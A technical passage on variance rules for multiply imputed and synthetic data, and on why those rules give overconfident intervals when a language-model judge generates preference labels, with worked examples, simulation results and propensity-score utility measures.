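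*Inference for Partially Synthetic, Public Use Microdata Sets* (Reiter, 2003) derives the rule for partially synthetic data, where the agency has every answer and chooses which ones to replace. If the agency's model is right, the average estimate over a very large number of synthetic versions equals the estimate from the original answers, so only the original sample's uncertainty remains. $u$ estimates this uncertainty because each synthetic dataset has the same respondents and design as that sample. Because no answers were missing, the full $b$ drops out and only $b/m$ is added to $u$.

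The fully synthetic rule comes from Raghunathan, Reiter and Rubin (2003), in *Multiple imputation for statistical disclosure limitation*. Its minus sign looks odd, since more uncertainty within each dataset lowers the final figure. Let $U$ be the variance of the estimate from the human sample, and $V$ the variance that comes from drawing a synthetic sample. The analyst needs $U$, but a synthetic sample may differ from the human one in size or design, so $u$ estimates only $V$. The estimates $q_i$ differ from one another both because the agency drew different parameters, which contributes $U$, and because it drew different records, which contributes $V$. Thus:

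$$b \approx U + V, \qquad u \approx V, \qquad \text{so} \qquad b - u \approx U$$

Averaging $m$ datasets adds a further $(U+V)/m$, which $b/m$ estimates. The total is $(b-u)+b/m$, which rearranges to the rule in the table.

Raab, Nowok and Dibben (2014), in *Practical data synthesis for large samples*, derive the rule this way but disagree with its inventors, Raghunathan and colleagues, about why it has a minus sign. The inventors attributed the sign to drawing each synthetic sample from its own imputed population. Raab and colleagues show that the rule can be derived without such populations. The analyst subtracts $u$ only to recover $U$, so the subtraction is unnecessary if $U$ can be found another way.

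### A worked example

Suppose five synthetic datasets of 1,000 answers each give shares of 0.62, 0.60, 0.64, 0.61 and 0.63. The combined estimate is their mean, 0.62. The variance between the five shares, $b$, is 0.00025, and the average sampling variance within each dataset, $u$, is about 0.000235. The intervals below extend 1.96 standard errors each way. Published methods use a t distribution, which gives wider intervals when there are few datasets.

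| Rule | Variance | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing data | 0.000235 + 1.2 × 0.00025 = 0.000535 | 0.023 | 57.5% to 66.5% |
| Fully synthetic | 1.2 × 0.00025 − 0.000235 = 0.000065 | 0.008 | 60.4% to 63.6% |
| Partially synthetic | 0.000235 + 0.2 × 0.00025 = 0.000285 | 0.017 | 58.7% to 65.3% |

Using the wrong rule makes a conclusion look more or less certain than it is. For partially synthetic data, the missing-data rule makes the standard error more than a third too large, while the fully synthetic rule makes it less than half the correct size.

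Even for fully synthetic data, a standard error of 0.008 should make an analyst suspicious. An estimate of 62% from 1,000 real people has a standard error of 0.015, and synthetic answers fitted to those people's answers can't contain more information about the population than the real answers do. Reaching 0.008 would take about 3,600 real people. When the human and synthetic samples are the same size and the agency draws parameters properly, $b$ should be about twice $u$, but here the two are nearly equal. The five estimates may have come out close together by luck, or the agency may have used plug-in sampling.

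The fully synthetic rule fails badly under plug-in sampling. Because the parameters stay the same across datasets, $b$ estimates only $V$, and the rule gives $(1+1/m)V - V = V/m$. The estimated standard error would therefore fall towards zero as an analyst requested more datasets, even though no more people had been surveyed.

### When the variance comes out negative

With five datasets, $b$ is only a rough estimate. If the lowest and highest shares in the example had been 0.605 and 0.635 instead of 0.60 and 0.64, $b$ would have been 0.00016 and the fully synthetic rule would have given a negative variance, −0.00004, which has no corresponding standard error.

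The variance estimate is often negative when there are few synthetic datasets. When the synthetic and human samples are the same size, the approximate chi-squared distribution of $b$ implies a negative estimate about 20% of the time with five datasets, 9% with ten and 0.1% with fifty. For five synthetic datasets twice as large as the human sample, the same calculation gives 11%, and Raab and colleagues found negative variances in approximately 11% of 10,000 simulations with that set-up.

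The best remedy for a negative variance estimate is to generate more datasets. Otherwise analysts replace it with a positive value from an ad hoc formula, which works less well. In Raab and colleagues' simulations, 95% intervals that used one such replacement contained the true value only about 86% of the time for most of the quantities they estimated. Discarding the negative cases gave similar coverage. Coverage was low even though the variance estimates were 10% to 13% too high on average under these two approaches. The estimates varied so much that a few very large ones could raise the average while many others were too small, which made their intervals too narrow.

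Using few synthetic datasets can also make significance tests reject true hypotheses too often. *Significance tests for multi-component estimands from multiply imputed, synthetic microdata* (Reiter, 2004) extended the rules to test several quantities at once. With five fully synthetic datasets, a test of whether two regression coefficients were both zero wrongly rejected that hypothesis 7.2% of the time instead of the intended 5%. With twenty datasets, the rate was 5.6%.

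### Testing the partially synthetic rule

Reiter's 2003 paper tests the rules on artificial data with a known answer. In one simulation, he drew 100 values from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 10, replaced some of them, and produced five partially synthetic datasets. He checked whether a 95% interval for the mean contained zero, and repeated the procedure 5,000 times.

In one version he replaced 20 values chosen at random. In another he replaced only values above 10, as an agency might replace only high incomes. He also varied whether the synthesiser drew replacements from only the values being replaced or from the whole sample.

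| Values replaced | Source of replacements | Coverage, partially synthetic rule | Coverage, missing-data rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 at random | The replaced values | 94.5% | 96.7% |
| 20 at random | The whole sample | 92.6% | 94.9% |
| All above 10 | The replaced values | 94.5% | 95.0% |
| All above 10 | The whole sample | 20.7% | 28.8% |

Intervals from the original data also had 94.5% coverage, so the partially synthetic rule didn't reduce coverage when the synthesiser used the right source. The missing-data rule reached 96.7% only because it overestimated the variance, averaging 1.42 when the true variance was 1.10, which made its intervals wider than necessary. The fully synthetic rule gave a negative variance in every run, because replacing a few values changes the estimate only slightly and leaves $b$ much smaller than $u$.

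The last row of the table shows a failure of the synthesiser, which replaced large values with typical ones and so pulled the average estimate down from about 0 to −2.4. Both rules then produced intervals around the wrong number.

In another simulation, Reiter replaced every value of one variable and kept three others. The missing-data rule now overestimated the variance by a factor of more than two. The fully synthetic rule gave about half the true variance for a mean and two-thirds for one regression coefficient, but was nearly right for a second coefficient. An analyst who tested the rule only on the second coefficient could have concluded that it worked.

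In this simulation, the variance of one coefficient fell from 6.5 with two synthetic datasets to 4.5 with five and 3.3 with fifty, compared with 3.2 in the original data. Using more datasets removes more of the noise that synthesis added, but it can't reduce the uncertainty that comes from the human sample.

### Simpler variance estimates

Raab and colleagues noticed that analysts can often find $U$ without subtracting. Suppose the human and synthetic datasets are both simple random samples, in which everyone has an equal chance of selection, and the analyst would use the same method on either. Variance is inversely proportional to sample size, so with $n$ human records and $k$ records in each synthetic dataset, $U$ is about $uk/n$. If the agency replaced all the values, the variance of $\bar q$ is then:

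$$u\left(\frac{k}{n}+\frac{1+k/n}{m}\right) \text{ with parameter draws}, \qquad u\left(\frac{k}{n}+\frac{1}{m}\right) \text{ with plug-in sampling}$$

Neither formula can give a negative result, and both work with a single synthetic dataset, but the analyst has to know how many people were in the human sample.

In the worked example with 1,000 human answers, the standard error is 0.018 with parameter draws and 0.017 with plug-in sampling, both far more believable than 0.008. If the agency had instead fitted its model to 250 people's answers and still generated 1,000 answers per dataset, the standard error with parameter draws would be 0.034. Generating more synthetic answers could not reduce it below 0.031, the standard error from the 250 human answers alone.

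In the 10,000 simulations, 95% intervals from both formulas contained the true value between 94.7% and 95.4% of the time. Klein and colleagues get consistent results for linear regression using an exact method that doesn't rely on large samples. They find that when the human and synthetic samples are the same size, synthesis multiplies the variance of a coefficient by $1+1/m$ under plug-in sampling and by about $1+2/m$ with parameter draws.

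Raab and colleagues also tried the formulas on records of over 186,000 people from the Scottish Longitudinal Study, which links censuses to other official data. They used ten synthetic datasets to estimate how age, sex and marital status relate to long-term illness. With parameter draws, the standard error should in theory be about 1.1 times the one from the real records. The fully synthetic rule gave ratios from 0.7 to 2.2, and one variance estimate was negative. For datasets generated by decision trees, which split people into groups with similar values, the simple formula gave a ratio of almost exactly 1.1 for every coefficient.

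These results mean that the kind of synthetic data doesn't fully determine which rule applies. The partially synthetic rule also works when the agency has replaced every value, provided that the human and synthetic samples have the same size and design and the analyst would treat them alike. But if some real values remain and the analysis depends on them, the simple formulas don't work, and the analyst needs several datasets and the partially synthetic rule.

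### Survey design

Many surveys give some people a higher chance of selection, for example to include enough residents of a small region. Analysts correct for this with weights that make people from oversampled groups count for less. If the synthesiser doesn't use the weights, it reproduces the make-up of the sample instead of the population.

Mathur, Si and Reiter (2024), in *Fully synthetic data for complex surveys*, measured the error that results when a synthesiser ignores the sampling design. They treated 3.25 million census survey records as a population and gave each person a size measure and a yes-or-no characteristic. The characteristic was more common among people with larger sizes, and 76.5% of the population had it. They then sampled 500 people at a time, with a higher chance of selection for people with larger sizes. With the design ignored, the estimated share was off by about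 16%, equivalent to estimating about 89% instead of 76.5%, and the 95% intervals almost never contained the true value. For the mean of a second variable, the error was about 11%, and the intervals contained the true value about 30% of the time.

They solve this by undoing the survey design before fitting the synthesiser. They resample the survey, use the weights to build a large artificial population, and take a simple random sample from it. They then fit the synthesiser to that sample and generate one synthetic dataset. They repeat this $m$ times, which gives analysts datasets that need no weights. The extra round of sampling adds another $V$ to the spread between datasets, so the rule becomes $(1+1/m)b - 2u$.

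Subtracting twice makes negative results more common. They occurred in 17% to 26% of simulations with four datasets, 4% to 9% with ten, and none with fifty. Across the settings Mathur and colleagues tried, coverage was between 88% and 96%, usually slightly below the intended 95%.

Survey design also affects the standard error, even when the estimate is correct. In one of Raab and colleagues' simulations, the population consisted of ten groups with very different averages, and the survey sampled each group separately. An analyst who treated the data as a simple random sample would have calculated a variance more than 22 times too large.

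### Congeniality

Even with the right rule and the right design, the synthesiser's model has to be compatible with the analysis someone later runs. Statisticians call this congeniality, a term Xiao-Li Meng introduced for missing data in 1994. The derivation of the partially synthetic rule makes the stronger assumption that the agency and the analyst use the same model. In practice, the synthesiser's model has to include at least the relationships the analyst wants to study.

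Suppose 80% of younger adults and 40% of older adults prefer cautious advice, and the two groups are the same size, so the overall share is 60%. An agency surveys 500 people from each group, but its model includes only the overall share and assigns answers without regard to age. Analyses of the overall share will be sound, but only about 60% of younger synthetic people will prefer caution. With five datasets of 1,000 people each, the fully synthetic rule will typically give a 95% interval for the younger group of about 56% to 64%, far below the true value of 80%. With unlimited datasets the interval would narrow to about 57% to 63%, so generating more data would make the analyst more confident in a wrong answer.

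Raab and colleagues found the same failure in the Scottish data. In the real records, the association between being married and being free of long-term illness was stronger for men than for women. This difference disappeared in synthetic data generated by standard regression models that had no term for it. An analyst with only that data would have found no sign of the difference in any diagnostic plot. Synthetic data from decision trees reproduced it reasonably well, even though no one had specified it in advance. The trees were somewhat less exact where the regression model was correct, but that loss is often acceptable when the agency can't foresee every analysis.

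Finding out what the analyst plans to study can also reduce the problem. Staff at the Scottish Longitudinal Study generate a separate synthetic dataset for each research project, with only the variables it needs. Researchers use it to explore the data and write their code, and staff then run the final analysis on the real records. The US Census Bureau strongly discourages publishing results from synthetic data alone. Raab and colleagues attribute these policies to doubts about whether the synthesiser's model is correct. An analyst can't resolve those doubts by applying a combining rule to the synthetic data.

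## Do those rules still hold when a language model generates the data?

The combining rules use the spread between several synthetic datasets to calculate a margin of error. They work when an agency has fitted its synthesiser to a known sample of people. A developer can also apply them to datasets made by running an AI judge repeatedly over the same pairs. The margin of error then measures how much the judge's labels vary from run to run, which can be tiny even when the labels are far from what people would choose.

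### Five relabellings of the running example

Suppose the developer has the AI judge label all 50,000 pairs five times, and it prefers the cautious answer in 0.690, 0.692, 0.688, 0.691 and 0.689 of them. If the prompts came from real users, only the labels are synthetic, so the partially synthetic rule looks like the right one. The average share is 0.690, the variance within each dataset is $u = 0.69 \times 0.31 / 50{,}000 = 0.00000428$, and the variance between datasets is $b = 0.0000025$. The rule gives

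$$u + \frac{b}{m} = 0.00000428 + 0.00000050 = 0.00000478$$

The standard error is 0.0022, and the 95% interval is about 0.686 to 0.694. People in the validation sample preferred caution in 60% of pairs. With only 500 human labels, the interval for that estimate is 0.557 to 0.643, which is still entirely below the first interval. Changing the rule doesn't remove the discrepancy. The missing-data rule gives an interval of 0.685 to 0.695, and the fully synthetic rule gives a negative variance.

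For the interval to reach 0.60, the five shares would need a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points, but their standard deviation is 0.16 points. Running the judge another hundred times would only shrink $b/m$ and tighten the interval around 0.69.

Even an inconsistent judge can produce a small $b$, because random changes in its labels cancel out over 50,000 pairs. We would expect a spread of this size if any two runs labeled about a quarter of the pairs differently.

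### Which assumptions fail

The partially synthetic rule assumes that the synthetic versions average out to the estimate from the original human answers, which the agency used to fit its model. Nobody fitted the AI judge to the choices of this service's users, so the average over many relabellings approaches the judge's own rate, whatever the users would have said. $b$ does not reflect the difference between the judge's rate and the users' rate.

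The other failure is in how the repeated draws vary. Rubin called imputation proper when the draws vary enough to reflect everything unknown about the missing values, including uncertainty about the imputation model itself, so an agency draws a new parameter value before it generates each dataset. A language model's parameters stay the same from run to run, and only the sampling of its output varies. Holtdirk, Ahnert and colleagues (2026), in *Imputation of Public Opinion Data with Large Language Models*, point out that such draws are not proper imputation, since their spread needn't match the real uncertainty about the missing answers.

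Plug-in sampling also skips the parameter draw, but the analyst can correct the variance with a formula that uses the number of people in the human sample. A language model has no such number. *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (Huang, Wu and Wang, 2025) explains the difference by comparison with the parametric bootstrap, in which a statistician fits a model to, say, 500 answers and then repeatedly draws 500 new answers from it. The sample size determines how many answers it is justified to draw each time. Nobody knows the equivalent number for a model trained on an unknown mixture of human and synthetic text.

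They illustrate the danger with a survey question to which 40% of people would say yes, but a language model says yes 60% of the time. The interval is too wide to be useful with six or fewer simulated answers, and too narrow to contain 40% with about 18 or more. In the running example, an interval centred on 0.69 reaches 0.60 only if the developer treats the 50,000 AI labels as if there were only about 100.

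Huang and colleagues estimate how many simulated answers are defensible from similar questions that people have already answered. They look for the largest number at which the intervals still contain the human average on enough of those questions. In tests with eight models on US opinion surveys and school mathematics questions, the intervals missed about as often as intended or less often. The method needs human answers to start with, and its guarantee holds on average over questions like the ones used for calibration, so it doesn't extend to a new subject.

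### A large test on survey answers

Holtdirk and colleagues measured how much these failures matter in practice. They used language models and statistical methods to fill in more than 5 million answers from four public opinion surveys: a long-running US panel, the German election surveys of 2021 and 2025, and a US health survey. The main comparison used 140 opinion questions from the US panel.

For each question, the researchers sampled 500 respondents and deleted half of the answers under five settings. In one, they deleted answers completely at random. In two others, the chance of deletion depended on political ideology, with more conservative respondents likelier to lose their answers in one and more liberal respondents in the other. In the last two, the chance depended on the answer itself. Each method then filled the gaps, usually five times, using respondents' demographic details and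 ideology. The researchers estimated the slope of a regression of ideology on the opinion and combined the results with Rubin's missing-data rule, which is appropriate here. To measure coverage, they used the slope in the full pool of respondents as the true value.

They compared the language models with two main alternatives. MICE PMM, a standard form of multiple imputation, predicts each missing answer from the other variables, then copies the answer of a real respondent whose predicted answer is similar. TabPFN is a neural network pretrained on tables of data. Some language-model prompts also included the answers of the 10 or 100 most similar respondents as examples.

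| Method | Deleted at random | Deletion depends on ideology | Deletion depends on the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing deleted | 0.964 | 0.964 | 0.964 |
| Leave out people with missing answers | 0.957 | 0.914 | 0.886 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, no examples | 0.636 | 0.596 | 0.682 |
| gpt-oss-120b, no examples | 0.763 | 0.651 | 0.778 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, 100 examples | 0.843 | 0.782 | 0.846 |
| gpt-oss-120b, 10 examples | 0.907 | 0.839 | 0.889 |
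| gpt-oss-120b, 100 examples | 0.906 | 0.882 | 0.875 |
| TabPFN | 0.943 | 0.886 | 0.861 |
| MICE PMM | 0.957 | 0.954 | 0.884 |

Without examples, both language models had coverage far below 0.95. Leaving out the people with missing answers would have given better coverage in every column, but wider intervals. Examples helped a lot, probably because they tie the output to the human sample and so restore part of the first assumption. With 100 examples, gpt-oss-120b had a typical error within 0.004 of those of MICE PMM and TabPFN. Its intervals were 16% to 27% narrower than those of MICE PMM, but they contained the true slope less often. It also took about 15 minutes on data-centre chips, while the statistical methods took 1 to 7 seconds, mostly on a laptop.

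A closer check of two questions suggested that the intervals missed the true slope because of bias, rather than because they were too narrow. One question asked whether being ambitious helps a woman's chances of a top business job. Over 100 repetitions with answers deleted at random, Qwen3-30B-A3B with 100 examples got the slope wrong by 0.14 on average. Its estimates had a standard deviation of about 0.05, so the intervals should have been about 0.196 wide, and they averaged 0.198. Because they were centered too far from the true slope, only 19% contained it, compared with 93% for MICE PMM. On the other question, about how often people come across doctored videos, 96% of the same model's intervals contained the true slope.

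This unevenness makes it risky to check a model on one subject and trust it on another. Across the 14 US survey waves, coverage for MICE PMM never fell below 0.86. With 100 examples, coverage for the language models fell as low as 0.76 with gpt-oss-120b and 0.50 with Qwen3-30B-A3B. The worst topics were "race in America" and "gender and leadership". On both German election surveys, gpt-oss-120b had coverage of only 0.78, while MICE PMM stayed at 0.96 or above.

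The study covers one kind of estimate, a regression slope, and open-weight models of up to 120 billion parameters, and it contains no preference labels. But a developer who labels every pair with an AI judge, and shows the judge no human labels, is closest to the rows without examples. That developer is worse off in one respect, because half of the answers in this test were real and kept the estimate near the true value.

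### Why accuracy was a poor guide

Researchers usually judge simulated survey answers by how well they predict individual people's answers, or by how closely the overall share of each answer matches the human data. Both measures can mislead. A synthesiser that always fills in the majority's answer scores well on accuracy, as it does on the alternative annotator test, even though it erases the minority's answers.

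Total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of shares, would detect that mistake. But it doesn't depend on who gave which answer. If the model generates the right number of answers favouring caution but assigns them to the wrong people, the distance is zero even though the relationship with ideology has disappeared.

Holtdirk and colleagues ranked ten methods by total variation distance and by error in the slope. The two rankings were nearly the same when deletion depended on ideology (correlation 0.90) but almost unrelated when it depended on the answer itself (0.08). In the second case, the remaining answers are a distorted sample, and every method that learns from them reproduces the distortion. Prompting without examples avoids this, so it had the best total variation distance, but its coverage was among the worst.

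They also compared 84 ways of prompting Qwen3-30B-A3B. Rankings by accuracy, or by macro-F1 (a score that gives rare answers as much weight as common ones), correlated at most 0.32 with rankings by slope error or coverage. Noise would have limited these correlations to 0.58 to 0.69 even if the rankings truly agreed. With the smaller Qwen3-8B, however, both scores tracked slope error about as closely as noise allowed. One likely reason is that the larger model did best when it stated probabilities and the researchers drew answers from them, which necessarily lowers accuracy. A score that works for one generating model may therefore not work for another.

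The choice of score can also decide which method looks best. Wang, Guo and McCarty (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Revolutionize Survey Research?*, used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to fill in missing answers in a survey of Florida residents about Hurricane Milton. In the hardest test, they deleted a whole block of answers from people with at least two signs of vulnerability, such as low income and renting. Their best prompting method had a typical error of 1.44 points on a five-point scale, against 1.67 for the statistical method MICE PMM, and its average bias was only −0.12. But the average bias was small because larger errors in opposite directions cancelled out. Answers for the most vulnerable people were systematically too low, so anyone comparing vulnerable residents with the rest would have drawn the wrong conclusion.

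### Varying models and prompts

If repeated runs of one judge vary too little, a natural fix is to vary the judge. Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, found that small design choices, such as prompt wording or the choice of model, shifted text annotation results by 12 to 85 percentage points. They propose sampling over prompts, models and repeated runs, and reporting how stable the labels are. Their aim is to reduce variance, and they leave the remaining bias to methods that use validation data.

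Suppose five different judges prefer caution in 65%, 66%, 69%, 71% and 74% of the 50,000 pairs. The partially synthetic rule now gives an interval of about 0.66 to 0.72. This is more than seven times as wide as before, but it still excludes 0.60 because the rule treats the average over many judges as correct. That assumption would be reasonable if the judges' errors were independent and tended to cancel out.

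Several researchers have measured how far that is from true, using a formula that survey statisticians apply when they interview several people from the same neighbourhood. If the errors of $n$ judges have an average correlation of $\rho$, the panel carries about as much information as this many independent judges:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) applies this calculation to preference pairs, where a judge errs by choosing the answer that the benchmark marks as worse. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applies it to questions about whether one sentence follows from another, each labeled by 100 people. The appendix of *SynthAVE* (2026) reports the same calculation for labels in online retail.

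| Study | Panel | Average error correlation | Equivalent independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues | 5 open-weight models with 2 prompts each | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues | GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Kohli | 9 models from 7 families | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 combinations of model and prompt | 0.36 | 2.6 |

The three leading models were right on 91% to 93% of the pairs, far more often than the open-weight ones. But they erred together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent, and coming from different companies did little to prevent this. Kohli found that when all nine judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would almost always have been right. More complex vote weighting closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that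 of independent judges.

The evidence on what kind of variety helps is mixed. In *SynthAVE*, errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, so adding a new family helped more than adding a new prompt. Hossain and colleagues found a clear advantage for new families on one preference benchmark but none on another. Adding weaker open-weight judges to a panel of six leading models doubled its effective size from 1.9 to 3.8, but a majority vote of the three leading models alone was still more accurate.

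Without human labels, a varied panel can show how much a result depends on arbitrary choices. If two judges put the share for caution at 65% and 74%, at least one is wrong about people, though judges that agree may both be wrong. The developer can also avoid one source of false confidence by treating each pair, rather than each vote, as an observation. In one set of 100-pair samples, Hossain and colleagues found a significant result 79% of the time when they counted every vote separately, compared with 52% when they counted pairs. However, the developer can't measure the correlation between errors, because identifying an error requires a trusted label.

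### Asking for a probability distribution

A judge can also predict how people will split, for example 70% for caution and 30% for directness, and the developer can draw labels from that distribution. This avoids turning a slight preference into unanimity. In Holtdirk and colleagues' preliminary tests, the best of the 84 prompting methods for Qwen3-30B-A3B asked the model to state probabilities and gave it the 100 most similar respondents as examples.

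Asking for probabilities was not enough by itself. The rows without examples in the coverage table come from prompts that also asked for a distribution. For gpt-oss-120b, the researchers generated one distribution for each missing answer and drew all five imputations from it, so the differences between datasets reflected that distribution but not uncertainty about whether it was right. If an AI judge's probabilities average 69–31 where people split 60–40, labels drawn from them will also split about 69–31. A developer without human labels learns only what split the model predicts, and Kuric and colleagues' work on visual designs shows that such predictions can make people look more divided than they are.

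### Repeated sampling as a test for missing information

van Buuren (2026), in *LLMs as Implicit Imputers*, takes a different approach and asks whether repeated answers at least become more varied when a model has less to go on, as proper imputations would. The experiment used 400 paragraphs with a factual question about each. GPT-4o mini answered every question ten times at each of five levels of context, from the whole paragraph down to none of it.

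Entropy and confidence both summarise the ten answers, where confidence is the share of the most common answer. Among 148 questions that depended heavily on the paragraph, accuracy fell to 0.05 as the text disappeared, but confidence remained at 0.52. Entropy rose steadily and predicted accuracy somewhat better. With half of each paragraph left, entropy explained 24% of the variation in accuracy across all 400 questions, while confidence explained 19%.

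van Buuren also defines a resolution ratio, the fraction of the entropy without context that a given amount of context removes. With $H_0$ for the entropy without context and $H(C)$ for the entropy with context $C$, it is

$$\rho_R = \frac{H_0 - H(C)}{H_0}$$

or zero if context makes the answers more varied. The full paragraph removed about 80% of the entropy. A developer could calculate the same ratio for an AI judge with and without a description of the service's users, at no cost in human labels. A high ratio would mean that the description made the labels more consistent. It wouldn't show that they had moved closer to the users' choices.

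About 10% of the questions show a limit of the method. When asked what "AFC" stands for without a paragraph about American football, GPT-4o mini consistently gave the Asian football body, so entropy was zero even though the answer was wrong. The AI judge's lean towards caution may also be an error that repeats on every run, in which case resampling would not reveal it.

### Modelling the judge's errors

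The most ambitious repair tries to infer the error rates from the repeated labels themselves. Suppose each item has a hidden true state, yes or no, and a judge says yes to 90% of the true items and 20% of the false ones. Out of ten labels per item, the number of yeses will then cluster around nine for true items and two for false ones. The positions of the clusters reveal the error rates, and their sizes reveal the share of true items. In symbols, if $\theta$ is that share, $\varepsilon_0$ the rate of false yeses and $\varepsilon_1$ the rate of false noes, the number of yeses $k$ out of $N$ labels follows

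$$k \sim (1-\theta)\,\text{Bin}(N,\varepsilon_0) + \theta\,\text{Bin}(N,1-\varepsilon_1)$$

This is a latent class model, which assumes that repeated labels of the same item are independent once the true state is fixed. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (Zhang and Martinez, 2025) tested that assumption on 52,500 judgments by seven open-weight models about whether an answer to a reasoning question was correct. On the half of the benchmark with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, ten labels of one item gave as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent labels, and a model that was wrong about an item tended to be wrong all ten times.

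The counts therefore clustered at zero and ten. A nearly perfect judge would produce the same pattern, so the standard model underestimated the total error rate in all 42 combinations of model, prompt and benchmark. Its 95% intervals for the rate of false yeses never contained the value calculated from human labels.

Zhang and Martinez replace each binomial distribution with a beta-binomial one, which lets every item have its own probability of a yes. The extra parameter, the correlation between labels of the same item, generally takes at least five labels per item to estimate. On the balanced half of the benchmark, the new intervals contained the true share and the true rate of false yeses about 90% of the time. They were also about twelve times wider, and the average interval for the rate of false yeses spanned 0.53.

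How much the model recovers depends on the difference between the judge's rate of yes answers on true items and its rate on false items, $J = (1-\varepsilon_1) - \varepsilon_0$. The method needs $J$ to be positive, since otherwise it swaps the two classes, and it works well only when $J$ is large. The estimated share of true items was off by an average of 0.027 when $J$ was above 0.8, 0.12 when $J$ was between 0.2 and 0.5, and 0.335 when $J$ was below 0.2. Measuring $J$ requires some human labels.

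If we take the human choice as the true state in the running example, the AI judge picks caution on 86.7% of the pairs where the person did and on 42.5% of the others, a gap of 0.44. With a gap of that size, the typical error in Zhang and Martinez's tests was larger than the 9-point difference the developer wants to detect. It is also doubtful in principle that the method suits preferences, because a pair on which people split 60–40 has no hidden yes or no to recover.

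The difficulty is clearest for a judge that always gives the same pair the same label. From its labels, the developer can learn only the overall rate of yeses, $(1-\theta)\,\varepsilon_0 + \theta\,(1-\varepsilon_1)$. With the figures from the validation sample, this is 0.40 × 0.425 + 0.60 × 0.867 = 0.69. The rate would also be 0.69 if people preferred caution on 69% of pairs and the judge never erred. The developer can't distinguish these two cases by running the judge more times, and needs human labels on some of the pairs to do so.

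## Can the synthetic dataset as a whole be told apart from human data?

Once a developer has human labels for some pairs, the broadest check is to compare the whole distribution of synthetic records with that of human records. Statisticians call the closeness of the two distributions general utility. If the distributions were identical, every analysis would give the same result on both, apart from sampling error, so the developer wouldn't have to list in advance everything worth preserving. The usual way to measure general utility is to mix human and synthetic records and test how well a classifier can separate them.

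### The propensity score mean squared error

A propensity score is the estimated probability that a record belongs to one group rather than another, in this case synthetic rather than human. *General and specific utility measures for synthetic data* (Snoke, Raab and colleagues, 2016) turns these probabilities into a single number, the propensity score mean squared error (pMSE), in four steps.

1. Pool $n_1$ human and $n_2$ synthetic records, $N$ in all, and mark each with its source. The synthetic share is $c = n_2/N$.
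2. Fit a classifier, such as a logistic regression, that predicts the source from the other variables.
3. Use it to give each record $i$ a probability $\hat p_i$ of being synthetic.
4. Average the squared distance between those probabilities and $c$:

$$\text{pMSE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(\hat p_i - c)^2$$

If the variables carry no information about the source, the best prediction for every record is $c$ and the pMSE is 0. With equal numbers of human and synthetic records, perfect separation gives a pMSE of 0.25.

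In the running example, people labelled 500 pairs and chose caution in 300. Suppose the developer draws 500 other pairs with AI labels, of which 345 favour caution, and uses the label as the only predictor. The AI judge gave 345 of the 645 cautious labels, so each of those records gets a probability of 0.535. It gave 155 of the 355 direct labels, so those get 0.437. Then

$$\text{pMSE} = \frac{645\,(0.535-0.5)^2 + 355\,(0.437-0.5)^2}{1000} \approx 0.0022$$

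This is less than 1% of the maximum. Someone who guessed "AI" for every cautious label and "human" for every direct one would be right only 54.5% of the time. The same difference in labels roughly doubles the weight a reward model gives to caution, so two datasets that are hard to tell apart can still train noticeably different models.

### The value to expect by chance

Two samples from the same source also differ a little by luck, and the classifier fits those differences, so the pMSE is above zero even for perfect synthetic data. Snoke and colleagues work out how far above. For a logistic regression with $k$ parameters, including the intercept, they find that a correct synthesiser gives

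$$E[\text{pMSE}] = \frac{(k-1)(1-c)^2c}{N}, \qquad \text{SD}(\text{pMSE}) = \frac{\sqrt{2(k-1)}\,(1-c)^2c}{N}$$

The pMSE ratio divides the observed value by this expectation, so a correct synthesis should score about 1. The standardised pMSE subtracts the expectation and divides by the standard deviation, so a correct synthesis should score about 0.

Snoke and colleagues checked the formulas on simulated datasets of 5,000 records with ten variables. Correct syntheses had average ratios between 0.995 and 1.013. Syntheses that ignored the correlations between variables had ratios of 21 when the true correlation was 0.1 and 158 when it was 0.9. The corresponding standardised values were 104 and 821. Since no synthesis of real data is exactly correct, they consider the ratio more useful than the standardised form, which they find too sensitive to small differences.

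This null value is too small for an AI judge. It applies when an agency has fitted its synthesiser to the same human sample it uses for the comparison. The synthetic averages then vary around that sample's averages, and the only random error comes from drawing the synthetic records. But nobody fitted the AI judge to these 500 human labels. Even if its labels followed the same distribution as people's, the human and AI sample averages would each differ from that distribution's averages by a different random amount.

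In the proof by Snoke and colleagues, the difference between the human and synthetic averages has variance $V/n_2$, where $V$ is the variance of the predictors. For two independent samples it is $V/n_1 + V/n_2$. Their paper doesn't derive this case, but putting the larger variance through the remaining steps gives

$$E[\text{pMSE}] = \frac{(k-1)\,c(1-c)}{N}$$

One row of their simulation supports the change. When the ten variables were uncorrelated in the population, the synthesiser that ignored correlations matched the population but did not reproduce the small accidental correlations in the human sample. The classifier had 55 predictors, of which 45 were products of two variables and so measured those correlations. If the larger variance applies to these 45 and the smaller one to the other 10, the expected ratio is (10 + 2 × 45)/55 = 1.82, and the simulation gave 1.81.

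For the running example, $k$ is 2. The formula for a fitted synthesiser gives 0.000125 and a ratio of 17.7, while the formula for independent samples gives 0.00025 and a ratio of 8.8. With a single yes-or-no predictor, the second ratio equals the ordinary chi-squared statistic for comparing two shares, so a difference this large would arise by chance about 0.3% of the time.

The correction is a factor of $N/n_1$, which is 2 for samples of equal size but can be far larger. If the developer compared the 500 human-labelled pairs with all 49,500 others, a perfect AI judge would score about 100 under the formula for a fitted synthesiser, when it should score 1.

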